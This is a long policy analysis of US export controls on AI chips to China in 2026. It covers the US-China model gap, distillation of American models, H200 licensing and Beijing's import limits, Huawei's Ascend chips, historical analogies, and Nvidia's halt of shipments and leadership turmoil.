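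The food-delivery company Meituan says it went further and trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds the claim plausible. LongCat needed about 10²⁵ operations, and at the efficiency Huawei has reported for a smaller cluster, the final training run would have taken about a month. LongCat performs only about as well as the smaller, cheaper American models. Still, Cunningham concludes that export controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers build their models rather than whether they can.

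Training on Huawei's chips is much slower, however. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs would need 49 days to train a model like K3, while 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do it in about five. The gap is smaller for inference, or running the finished model, because it depends more on memory, and three to five Ascends can do the work of one GB300. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for the most important training. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help.

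Researchers also need compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham estimates that the final training run may take a fifth or less of a project's computing, and that most of the rest goes to experiments. Liang similarly attributed the gap in talent to Chinese researchers having fewer chances to try things. And once a Chinese lab publishes a good method, an American lab can use it on far more chips. Chips therefore still matter, even though better algorithms explain how China keeps up as well as it does.

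### How far behind the models are

On the day of Amodei's panel, Bloomberg reported Hassabis as saying that China's technology was just months behind. Six months later, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months, averaged over models (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Buchanan had said eight to ten months. Liang estimated six to 18 months (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*).

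Chhabra spoke just before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field*, Zimmermann (2026) wrote that Moonshot was quickly catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* described the model as close to the best American ones and much cheaper. It also reported that investors had sold Nvidia shares because they feared AI might need fewer chips than they had thought.

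Independent test scores also suggest a small gap. The website *US vs China* quotes the 2026 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best Chinese model 2.7 percentage points behind the best American one. In early 2023 the gap was between 17.5 and 31.6 points. But the 2.7-point figure is older than K3, and a few points on a leaderboard can't be converted into months. Public scores may also understate the American lead, because companies can hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

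A lead of six to nine months is surprisingly short for such a large gap in compute. If training costs fall by a factor of four each year, as Amodei assumes, a lab would trail by roughly six months if its rival had twice its compute, and by roughly nine months if its rival had 2.8 times as much. The national gap is about five times on the lowest estimate above, and Liang put DeepSeek's at twenty, so something else must be helping Chinese labs.

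### Copying from American models

Anthropic's explanation is distillation, in which a lab sends many questions and tasks to a better model, such as Claude, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This takes far less compute than discovering the same abilities through trial and error. Chhabra said that virtually all of China's leading labs were doing it to Anthropic and other American companies, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them. He thought the US could have been a year to 18 months ahead without distillation.

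If he is right, copying has cut the American lead in half. That would also explain much of the mismatch with compute, since by the same rough check a lead of 12 to 18 months corresponds to a compute advantage of four to eight times. But Anthropic has an interest in this explanation, because it sells the models that others copy and wants tighter controls on China. Outsiders can't check how far behind Chinese labs would be if they hadn't copied. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business in July that the government was looking for stolen American technology in Chinese models and might impose sanctions. Huang answered that learning from other AI is "fundamental to intelligence", though he thought companies should face consequences for breaking contracts.

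Distillation suggests that the chip shortage holds China back more than a comparison of finished models would show, which supports Amodei's argument. But it also means that withholding chips delays China less than he hopes, because a Chinese lab can get part of what it lacks over the internet. The lab still needs compute to train its own model and serve customers, and copying alone is unlikely to put it ahead.

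Smuggled and rented chips could also explain some of the mismatch, as could waste at American labs with plenty of chips, which Lin suspected. But if Yao is right that China trails partly because its researchers avoid risks and its businesses won't pay much for software, chips explain even less of the gap. He also said that OpenAI started on these models in 2022 and Chinese companies in 2023, so some of the gap may be due to the later start.

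Amodei is right that a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI back, and Huang is wrong that China has enough. But the lead that chips have given the US seems to be six to eighteen months, and nobody has separated the effect of the embargo from that of American spending.

### What a million H200s would add

The January rule might let about 1 million H200s into China. How much compute they would add depends on displacement:

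Net added compute = number of chips × compute per chip × (1 − displacement)

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so with a displacement of 0.5 the sum is 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 500,000.

| Displacement | Net added compute (H100-equivalents) | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of China's total at the end of 2025 | Share of what Nvidia adds in the US in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 114% | 95% | 6% |
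| 0.5 | 500,000 | 57% | 48% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 100,000 | 11% | 10% | 0.6% |

China's total is a forecast by the market researcher IDC, reported by Tao, of 1,037 exaflops (quintillions of 16-bit operations a second), or about 1.05 million H100s. It doesn't include computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, and may miss smuggled chips. The American figure assumes that 70 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents go to the US, which has about that share of the world's compute. It leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips.

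If the sales displaced nothing, they would nearly double the compute China had at the start of 2026, but would equal only about three weeks of what Nvidia adds in the United States. Huang could fairly point out that America would stay far ahead. Amodei could answer that he cares about how long China takes to reach a dangerous capability, and doubling its compute would shorten that time by about six months on his own assumption about costs.

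For now the top row is the most realistic. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys 10,000 H200s and cancels an order for Ascends. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, the next company in the queue buys those Ascends, and China gets both sets of chips. Huawei's output depends on how much HBM it can get and how many good processors SMIC can produce. Importing H200s uses up neither, because they come with their own processors and memory. This fits what Liang told investors, according to 虎嗅网's summary, which was that production capacity was the only real bottleneck for Chinese chips.

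Huang told Patel that Huawei's chips would make up for any that Nvidia didn't sell, which assumes a displacement close to one. For that to be true, Chinese factories would need to have unsold AI chips or idle capacity. That could happen later if production grows a lot and buyers still prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that buyers will keep preferring Nvidia for training for at least a few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Huawei might also invest less in new production if it expected to lose customers, but that would take years to reduce its output.

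Even then, 0.9 would be hard to reach. In the formula, an H200 that displaces Chinese chips adds nothing to China's total compute. That is true only if it replaces chips with the same combined compute, or about 1.7 average Ascends. If each H200 replaced only one Ascend, China would still gain about 40 percent of the H200's computing power.

Chinese companies already rent chips abroad, which is a better reason to expect a gain of less than the full million. A company that now rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia might stop once it has its own in Shanghai, in which case the purchase would add little to the computing power it can use. Nobody knows how common that would be.

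National totals also don't show how much one lab could gain. The 50,000 GB300s Liang wanted equal about 125,000 H200s, so a million H200s would be enough for eight such clusters, and the three million that McGuire modelled would be enough for 24. Even if displacement somehow reached 0.9, the remaining 100,000 H100-equivalents would be five times what Liang said DeepSeek had in May.

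## Whether export limits strengthen Chinese chipmakers

Huang thinks the shortage also strengthens Chinese chipmakers, and that this effect will outlast any lead in AI models. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia buy from its Chinese competitors. In May 2026 he told CNBC that Nvidia had "largely conceded that market to them", as eWeek reported, and that Huawei could have "an extraordinary year". A year earlier, he told investors that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad", according to ABC News.

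For export limits to strengthen Chinese chipmakers, those companies first have to take the orders Nvidia loses. They then have to spend the money on better chips and more production, while their new customers write software for the chips and report faults. Eventually they have to make enough good chips to sell abroad. There is fairly good evidence that Chinese chipmakers are taking Nvidia's orders and that customers are writing software and reporting faults. Progress on better chips and more production is slow, and exports have barely begun.

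### How much of the market Nvidia has lost

Huang told the Associated Press in June that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* quotes him saying the company has "now dropped to zero". The research firms Bernstein and IDC also found a steep fall, but not to zero.

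| Period | Nvidia's share | Huawei's share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | about 95% | not given | Huang |
| 2024 | 66% | not given | Bernstein |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | IDC |
| All of 2026 (forecast) | about 8% | about 50% | Bernstein |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, probably because the two firms count different things. According to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China between January and June, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier.

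Very few of those chips can have been licensed H200s. 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), citing Nvidia's August filing, reports that licensed H200 sales brought in less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue for the quarter. At about $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC didn't say what the others were, or whether they included Blackwell chips that are illegal to ship to China. Some may have come through middlemen. Tom's Hardware notes that Huang was talking only about direct sales. His "zero" is therefore close to correct for Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese data centres, but it doesn't show how many Nvidia chips they use.

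Chinese chipmakers have grown. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the half-year, up from a little over 300,000. Alibaba's chip company T-Head had 7 percent of the market, Cambricon 5, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks sold more than the year before. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, about twice Huawei's gain.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, went further than IDC, telling journalists in September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to Huawei's own data. He added that Nvidia's share was hard to measure.

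### Higher prices for the same chips

Xu gave that answer at a session described in LiveNews.co.nz's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026). In the Chinese transcript on 凤凰网, he also said that Huawei was limited by how many chips it could make, not by demand, and that he wanted its suppliers to expand faster. He expected supply to catch up with demand around 2029 worldwide and perhaps later in China. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's phone business, said the same month that phones and Ascend chips both need China's scarce advanced chipmaking capacity.

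When a company already sells every chip it can make, extra customers don't let it sell more, but they do let it charge more. 虎嗅网 cites a Reuters report that sellers were asking at least 250,000 yuan for an Ascend 950DT card in September, 20 to 50 percent more than two months before. The cheaper 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. These are asking prices, and buyers may have paid less. But 250,000 yuan is about $37,000, more than the price of an H200, and the 950DT has half the H200's computing power. Few customers would probably pay that if they could freely order H200s.

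Nvidia's absence probably brings Huawei money. It is unclear how much of it Huawei keeps, because Huawei reportedly raised its prices due to the cost of high-bandwidth memory, and Cambricon was raising its prices too.

It's also unclear how much difference the money makes. Huawei's yearly revenue is about $126 billion, most of it from other products, so it could pay for Ascend's development without a seller's market. It isn't short of new designs either. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that Huawei has moved its next training chip forward by three quarters.

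Revenue from AI chips matters more to small companies that sell little else. Iluvatar CoreX reportedly doubled its shipments to ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, to 100,000 chips this year, and handed over some it had meant to use itself. Two other start-ups, Moore Threads and MetaX, went public in Shanghai in December 2025. MetaX's share price rose almost eightfold on its first day, nine days after Trump announced that China could buy the H200, so investors evidently didn't expect American competition to ruin the company.

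Over several years, high prices and a guaranteed market should also lead Chinese factories and memory makers to expand. But they can't buy the best lithography machines because the US and its allies won't sell them. Limits on chip exports send customers to Huawei, but limits on machines and memory keep it from serving them. Huang's warning would be much more worrying if China could buy the machines. According to ABC News, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that the controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to keeping America's lead.

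### DeepSeek's move to Ascend

Software for Huawei's Ascend chips doesn't depend on lithography machines, and it has developed quickly. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on them, and on September 30 it published a set of software components for the chips. One of these, TileKernels, lets a developer use the same commands on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. Another, DeepGEMM-Ascend, keeps the interface of a DeepSeek library that handles a model's multiplications. A company that switches to Huawei's chips still has to tune and test its model, but it can keep more of its code and reuse DeepSeek's solutions.

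DeepSeek is also moving its own work to Huawei's chips. It plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Those chips would be equivalent to about 80,000 Nvidia H100s, four times what DeepSeek's founder reportedly said it had in May. In December DeepSeek said Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

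Liao Heng, the chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design company, said in the September session that software had been Ascend's biggest obstacle two years earlier. He thought CUDA now mattered much less to leading labs, because they write so much of their low-level code themselves and have new programming languages for it. Liao has a commercial interest in this view, but it matches what Patel said to Huang about American labs.

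Nvidia gave shareholders a similar warning in its August filing, saying that its difficulty competing in China was helping rivals build up their customer and developer bases. The filing deserves more weight than Huang's interviews because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors about its risks.

This evidence mostly concerns inference. Li (2026) found in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Xu said that customers' tests of training on the 950DT had gone fairly well and that he expected many models to be trained on it from 2027. If that happens, Huang's fear about software will have come true in China. It might have happened even without export limits, since Chinese labs already had good reason to keep a second supplier.

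### Ascend sales outside China

Huawei wants to sell AI chips abroad. Guo Ping, who chairs its supervisory board, told new employees that the company's goal in computing was to become Nvidia and to have any large model in the world run well on Huawei chips, according to a summary of his talk in *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026). Uko (2026), in *China’s Huawei to enter South Korean AI chip market*, reported in July that Huawei planned to offer South Korean customers clusters of 8,192 chips. Huawei has also looked at Malaysia and Egypt as markets.

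Then in September Huawei shelved its plans for a global AI chip rollout, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Xu said Huawei was running tests and supplying small quantities in a few countries. It would put Chinese customers first and sell abroad only to buyers who couldn't get anything else or wanted an alternative.

Chinese demand for Huawei's Ascend chips is so high partly because Nvidia is absent from China, and that demand keeps the chips in the country. If a million H200s arrived, some Chinese companies would need fewer Ascends, and Huawei would have chips to spare for buyers in Kuala Lumpur or Cairo. Over the next few years, selling H200s to China could therefore lead Huawei to export sooner, which complicates Huang's case for selling them.

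Huang can answer that he is worried about the time when Huawei can supply both, which Xu estimates will be in 2029 or later. People who share Amodei's view of how soon powerful AI will arrive won't care much about the chip market of the 2030s, but anyone who expects slower progress should care about it.

### Self-reliance before the controls

The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before the US restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund with about 139 billion yuan in 2014, and its 2015 "Made in China 2025" plan aimed to replace foreign components with Chinese ones. Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in October 2018.

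But American pressure made the policy more urgent. In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which nearly closed before Trump replaced the ban with a fine. In 2019 Washington put Huawei on the Entity List. China's chip fund raised about 204 billion yuan in its second round that year and 344 billion in its third, in 2024. It seems most likely that China would have built AI chips anyway and that the controls made it try harder.

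Xu's stated motive fits this. He called self-sufficiency inevitable because a country of 1.4 billion people wouldn't let others decide whether it could have chips. He said a less advanced chip was acceptable if its owner didn't have to worry about supply every day. Selling more H200s, in any volume, seems unlikely to change the mind of someone who thinks this way.

Beijing has also turned American chips away. In July 2025, when the US allowed H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), this offended Chinese officials, in a country that remembers the opium trade, and they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. Weeks later the internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips. Lutnick's remark was a cruder version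 of Huang's argument, and it shows a weakness in the plan, because customers are harder to lock in when they have been told that is the aim.

The same thing happened with the H200. Zafar's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* reports that in May 2026 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had American licences but no revenue from them yet, and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. Zafar adds that some of Huawei's new orders are reportedly due to government pressure. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) attributes Nvidia's decline to American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and the import approvals that Chinese companies need, but doesn't try to separate their effects.

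### What happened when sales were legal

The explanations predict different things. If American limits built up Huawei, its sales and prices should fall whenever Nvidia can sell, and developers should lose interest in its Ascend chips. If Beijing's policy is the deciding factor, lifting an American limit should make little difference. If factory capacity is the constraint, Huawei should make about as many chips whether or not Nvidia can sell, and only the price should change.

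| Period | Washington | Beijing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | Allowed Nvidia's best chips | Put few obstacles in the way | Nvidia had about 95% by Huang's account |
| 2024 | Allowed the H20 | Urged companies informally to buy Chinese | Nvidia had 66% |
| April to July 2025 | Blocked the H20 | Had nothing to block | Legal H20 sales stopped |
| From July 2025 | Allowed the H20 again | Discouraged, then banned purchases | Nvidia had about 40% for the year |
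| First half of 2026 | Licensed some H200s | Held back imports | Nvidia sold almost none; Huawei's shipments rose by up to 90% |

The first row is the best evidence for Huang. Chinese companies could buy Huawei's Ascend chips from 2019, but hardly any did while they could also buy Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia then lost almost a third of the market in two years while the US was limiting it to weaker chips, and before China had banned anything. But Nvidia's early dominance was partly due to another American measure. In 2020 the US stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, which left Huawei with few to sell, regardless of demand.

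The last two rows favour the other explanation. Washington twice allowed sales, and both times Nvidia's sales failed to recover because Beijing blocked them. Huang could reply that Beijing felt able to refuse only because the controls had already given it workable Chinese chips and a reason to prefer them, and he may well be right. But that is an argument that the 2022 controls were a mistake, not that selling the H200 would undo it. If Chinese chipmakers are now strong enough for Beijing to turn Nvidia away, an American export licence comes too late to hold them back.

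Since 2022, Washington has never allowed sales of a chip as good as the H200 at a time when Beijing let companies buy as many as they liked, so nobody has seen how that would affect Huawei. If it happens, the price of Huawei's Ascend 950DT would be the most useful early measure, because prices can fall within weeks while output takes years to respond. A sharp drop, followed by Chinese factories cancelling expansion plans, would be good evidence for Huang's argument. If the price fell but the factories kept expanding because Beijing was paying for it, that would weaken his argument.

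### Telecoms equipment

Supporters of the sales often point to telecoms, where Huawei became the world's largest supplier and the US no longer has a big maker of mobile network equipment. They don't want the same to happen with AI.

Export limits didn't cause that loss. In the late 1990s the American company Lucent was one of the two giants of the telecoms equipment industry, and it sold to China and had factories there. But it had lent its customers a lot of money to buy its equipment, and many of them went bankrupt when the telecoms boom ended in 2001. American phone companies had also split between incompatible mobile standards, while Europe settled on one. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and now belongs to Nokia. Huawei undercut its rivals' prices and offered foreign customers generous credit, backed by a $10 billion line from a Chinese state bank in 2004.

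American companies were selling in China the whole time, and that didn't stop Huawei. The later American bans on Huawei equipment limited purchases, not exports. One export limit clearly hurt Huawei, the opposite of the effect Huang describes. After the US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, Britain decided to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks, largely because it could no longer be sure what chips would be inside.

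### Electric cars

Tesla, one of Patel's examples, sold cars in China and also opened a factory in Shanghai at the end of 2019. It was the first foreign carmaker that China allowed to own its whole plant. In 2025, BYD, Tesla's largest Chinese competitor, sold more battery-electric cars worldwide than Tesla did.

Chinese drivers turned to BYD without any American export limit pushing them. China had subsidised electric cars for a decade before Tesla opened its factory there, and for several years it kept cars with South Korean batteries off the subsidy list, which gave Chinese battery makers time to grow. Many people in the industry think Tesla's arrival helped its rivals by training local suppliers and forcing weak carmakers to improve.

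This counts against the idea that an American presence keeps Chinese competitors small, but Nvidia's position would be somewhat different. Its chips come finished from Taiwan, so selling H200s wouldn't train a Chinese supplier to make them. Huawei would also have to win over programmers, not just buyers. The closest parallel is Beijing's approach. It let the foreign product in on terms that suited Chinese companies and protected the ones that weren't ready.

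### Smartphones

The phone industry is the closest example of what Huang fears, though Patel raised it to argue against him. For years, nearly all the phones that Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Huawei sold ran Google's Android, and many used processors from the American company Qualcomm. The US didn't keep the phone business, but American companies still supplied some of the underlying software and chips, which is roughly what Huang wants in AI.

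Washington then cut Huawei off from Google's apps in 2019 and from TSMC's chips in 2020, just after Huawei had briefly become the world's biggest phone seller. Its total revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. Huawei released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, three months after the first restrictions, and in 2023 it brought out a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Newer versions of HarmonyOS don't run Android apps. Huawei had been working on a substitute for Android before 2019, but it had little reason to use one while Google was willing to supply it. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, which Washington didn't cut off, still use Android.

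In this case, an export limit very probably created a Chinese rival to an American platform. It also kept Huawei out of the high-end phone market for about three years, as much time as Amodei hopes to gain by withholding chips.

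## What Washington, Beijing and Nvidia did after January 2026

The week the January rule came out, before Nvidia had shipped any chips under it, Reuters cited unnamed sources saying that Chinese customs authorities had told their agents not to let the H200 in. At the end of the month, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for a few large internet companies, but no deliveries followed that spring. For the rest of the year, Washington licensed far more chips than Beijing would accept.

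### Washington's licences and Beijing's limits

By May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but none had received any, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026) reports that Beijing had not yet formally approved imports and that Nvidia left China out of its revenue forecast. Beijing was therefore the obstacle when Kress warned investors that month, in remarks Zafar quotes, that Nvidia might earn nothing from its licences.

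In July, Reuters reported that BIS had approved three more buyers for Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE. Deliveries were still negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). The licences let each company buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten licences of that size would cover a million chips, about as many as the January rule might allow.

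Beijing planned to allow far fewer chips. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities for training. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes this to the technology publication The Information, which put the likely total below 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted the companies to favour Chinese processors for inference.

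This policy made sense for China. Chinese chips do fairly well at inference but badly at training, so China would import Nvidia's chips for training and save the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. For the United States, it was close to the worst way to divide the market, because each imported chip would go to the work that worries Amodei and Nvidia would lose most of the sales Huang wants.

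James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing began admitting some chips in August but required companies to keep outside the mainland most of the chips Washington allows them to buy. That left companies few places to put them, because the January rule doesn't cover chips for use in other countries. Hong Kong satisfied both governments' rules, because American export rules treat it as part of China while Chinese customs treats it as separate from the mainland. Chinese regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which may explain why so many reportedly ended up there.

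### How many H200s reached China

Nobody has published a count of deliveries. BIS gave Congress a list of licence applications and their status, but the list is confidential. The best public evidence is Nvidia's sales figures and what anonymous sources told reporters.

| Evidence | Period | H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's sales, under 1% of $89 billion | Three months to late July | Under 30,000 |
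| Nvidia's sales of $2.4 billion | Three months to October 25 | About 80,000 |
| Chips received by ByteDance and Tencent | By mid-August | About 20,000 |
| Chips received by "several" internet companies | By early November | About 10,000 each |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | Early November | About 600,000 |

The first two rows assume a price of $30,000 per chip. Kress gave the first figure in August and said that every shipment to China had complied with the American licences, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). She gave the second in November. It covers all licensed Hopper chips, so it may include some H20s, as well as equipment sold with the chips. The estimate of 80,000 is therefore probably too high, and Nvidia's total sales of H200s to China are unlikely to be much above 110,000.

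The number of chips on the mainland is smaller. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on July 14 that "very few" had been shipped. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) makes clear that he was counting Hong Kong too. If "several" companies means three to six, 30,000 to 60,000 chips had crossed into the mainland by November, plus small quantities through middlemen. That would be 3 to 6 percent of the million the rule might allow, and less computing capacity than Huawei's Horinger campus has.

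The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia says it sold to China in the quarter. Nearly all of them would also have had to arrive after Kessler's testimony, less than four months earlier. Nvidia may not yet have booked the sales, or middlemen may have bought the chips elsewhere. The figure came from two unnamed people and may also be wrong. If it is right, Beijing could add more than half of the computing capacity China had at the start of the year just by letting the chips in.

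Chinese companies still wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Companies that no longer needed Nvidia wouldn't pay so much, so Beijing was holding back demand. The high price supports Huang's view that his chips are attractive more than his view that Washington keeps them out.

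The RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card weaker than the H200, may matter more to Nvidia's business. American rules allow Nvidia to sell it in China, and in October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards, worth over $35 billion at list prices. A million H200s would bring in less. The orders might not be filled, because Beijing had stopped purchases of Nvidia chips before. But if Nvidia delivers the cards, many Chinese programmers will stay on CUDA even without the H200.

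### The AI Overwatch Act and other bills

While Beijing was turning chips away, Congress tried to gain a say over the export licences. On January 21, the day after Amodei's panel in Davos, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance the AI Overwatch Act. Brian Mast, the committee's Republican chair, had introduced the bill after Trump agreed to the H200 sales. It would treat exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries much like arms sales. The administration would have to notify Congress of a licence, and two committees would have 30 days to review it, during which Congress could vote to block it.

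David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, opposed the bill. Before the vote he endorsed a social media post that blamed it on Trump's opponents and singled out Amodei. Nvidia also opposed the bill and had an obvious reason to, since a month of public debate over each licence would further encourage Chinese customers to buy from someone else.

The bill might stop fewer sales than its supporters hope. A president can veto a resolution that blocks a sale, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has had a similar power over arms sales for decades and has never used it to stop one. The review would still force officials to explain each licence to Congress, and a president might hesitate to approve a licence he would have to defend in public.

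It isn't clear how far the bill has progressed since the committee vote. In July, Seth reported that Congress was preparing legislation to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment. In December, analysts still considered tougher action by Congress a possibility, so the bill had presumably not become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unfinished bills will lapse then.

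Another bill, the GAIN AI Act, would make chipmakers offer their chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate added it to the annual defence bill in 2025, but the final version left it out. The January rule partly serves the same purpose by making exporters certify that Chinese sales won't delay American orders. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would let BIS control the use of American chips over the internet as well as their export. BIS's November rule affects remote users indirectly, by restricting the hardware that foreign data centres can buy.

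Members of both parties also thought BIS was enforcing its existing rules too leniently. At Kessler's July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that BIS had added no Chinese companies to the Entity List since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that BIS was holding off on listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid worsening relations with Beijing. Meeks said Trump had turned export controls into a bargaining tool. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, criticised guidance from May that he thought might let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler replied that companies without a licence should report the violation themselves, which Huizenga called unacceptable.

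### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

On November 17, Kress, who had become interim chief executive five days earlier, told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" its licensed Hopper products to China and had none in its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Harvey Jones, Nvidia's new chair, said "national security dynamics" were changing the company's market.

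Jones's remark suggests that politics played a part. Huang had just resigned over a scandal involving China, and Congress had begun asking questions. But Nvidia also had a commercial reason to stop, because if hundreds of thousands of H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, sending more would have been pointless until Beijing let the chips in.

The halt cost Nvidia very little, because the $2.4 billion in Chinese sales was only about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter. The American government didn't earn much from the sales either, about $600 million if the 25 percent duty applied to the full price. Huang's case for the sales depends much more on their effect over many years than on this revenue.

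Huang's return about a week later doesn't seem to have restarted the shipments. On December 1, ABC News reported the halt and gave no sign of a reversal.

### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

The scandal began with Megaspeed, the Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, says that American officials were investigating whether Megaspeed supplied American computing to Chinese customers. Smuggling controlled chips into China would have broken American law, but renting out computing on chips that stayed in Southeast Asia might have been legal, because Washington put few limits on such rentals before November. In public discussion, people often call both "diversion".

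After the midterm elections on November 3, leaks revealed that Huang had had an undisclosed relationship with a woman who had been a Megaspeed executive. Huang has admitted the relationship. Other reports linked her to Chinese intelligence, which remains an allegation, and Sacks and Elon Musk have publicly cast doubt on it. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on November 12, and Rhodium Group says its board had asked him to go.

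According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department also reportedly waited months to put the company on the Entity List, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. If these reports are true, they matter more for export policy than the relationship does. A company may contact its regulator about an investigation, and the contact alone doesn't show that Nvidia caused the delay. On November 23 the department listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies.

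Earlier in the month, shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, BIS had issued its new rule on foreign data centres. Rhodium Group says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the rule, and calls it the biggest step on technology controls in Trump's second term. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use factories outside China, which could affect how fast Huawei and its rivals can grow.

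On the same November 17 call, Nvidia's board ruled out bringing Huang back, Duffy and Towfighi (2026) reported in *Nvidia board rules out Jensen Huang’s return as CEO during earnings call*. The board reinstated him within a week, 11 days after announcing his resignation. According to ABC News, it did so at Trump's behest. This puts the government in an awkward position because the president whose officials license Nvidia's exports, and whose Treasury collects a share of the proceeds, also had a say in who runs the company.

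### Huang's testimony

Huang answered questions from two House committees behind closed doors on December 1 and testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. In his written statement to the House, he argued, as he had all year, that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry faster and that the US couldn't "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China". Few people in Washington propose banning all chip sales, though.

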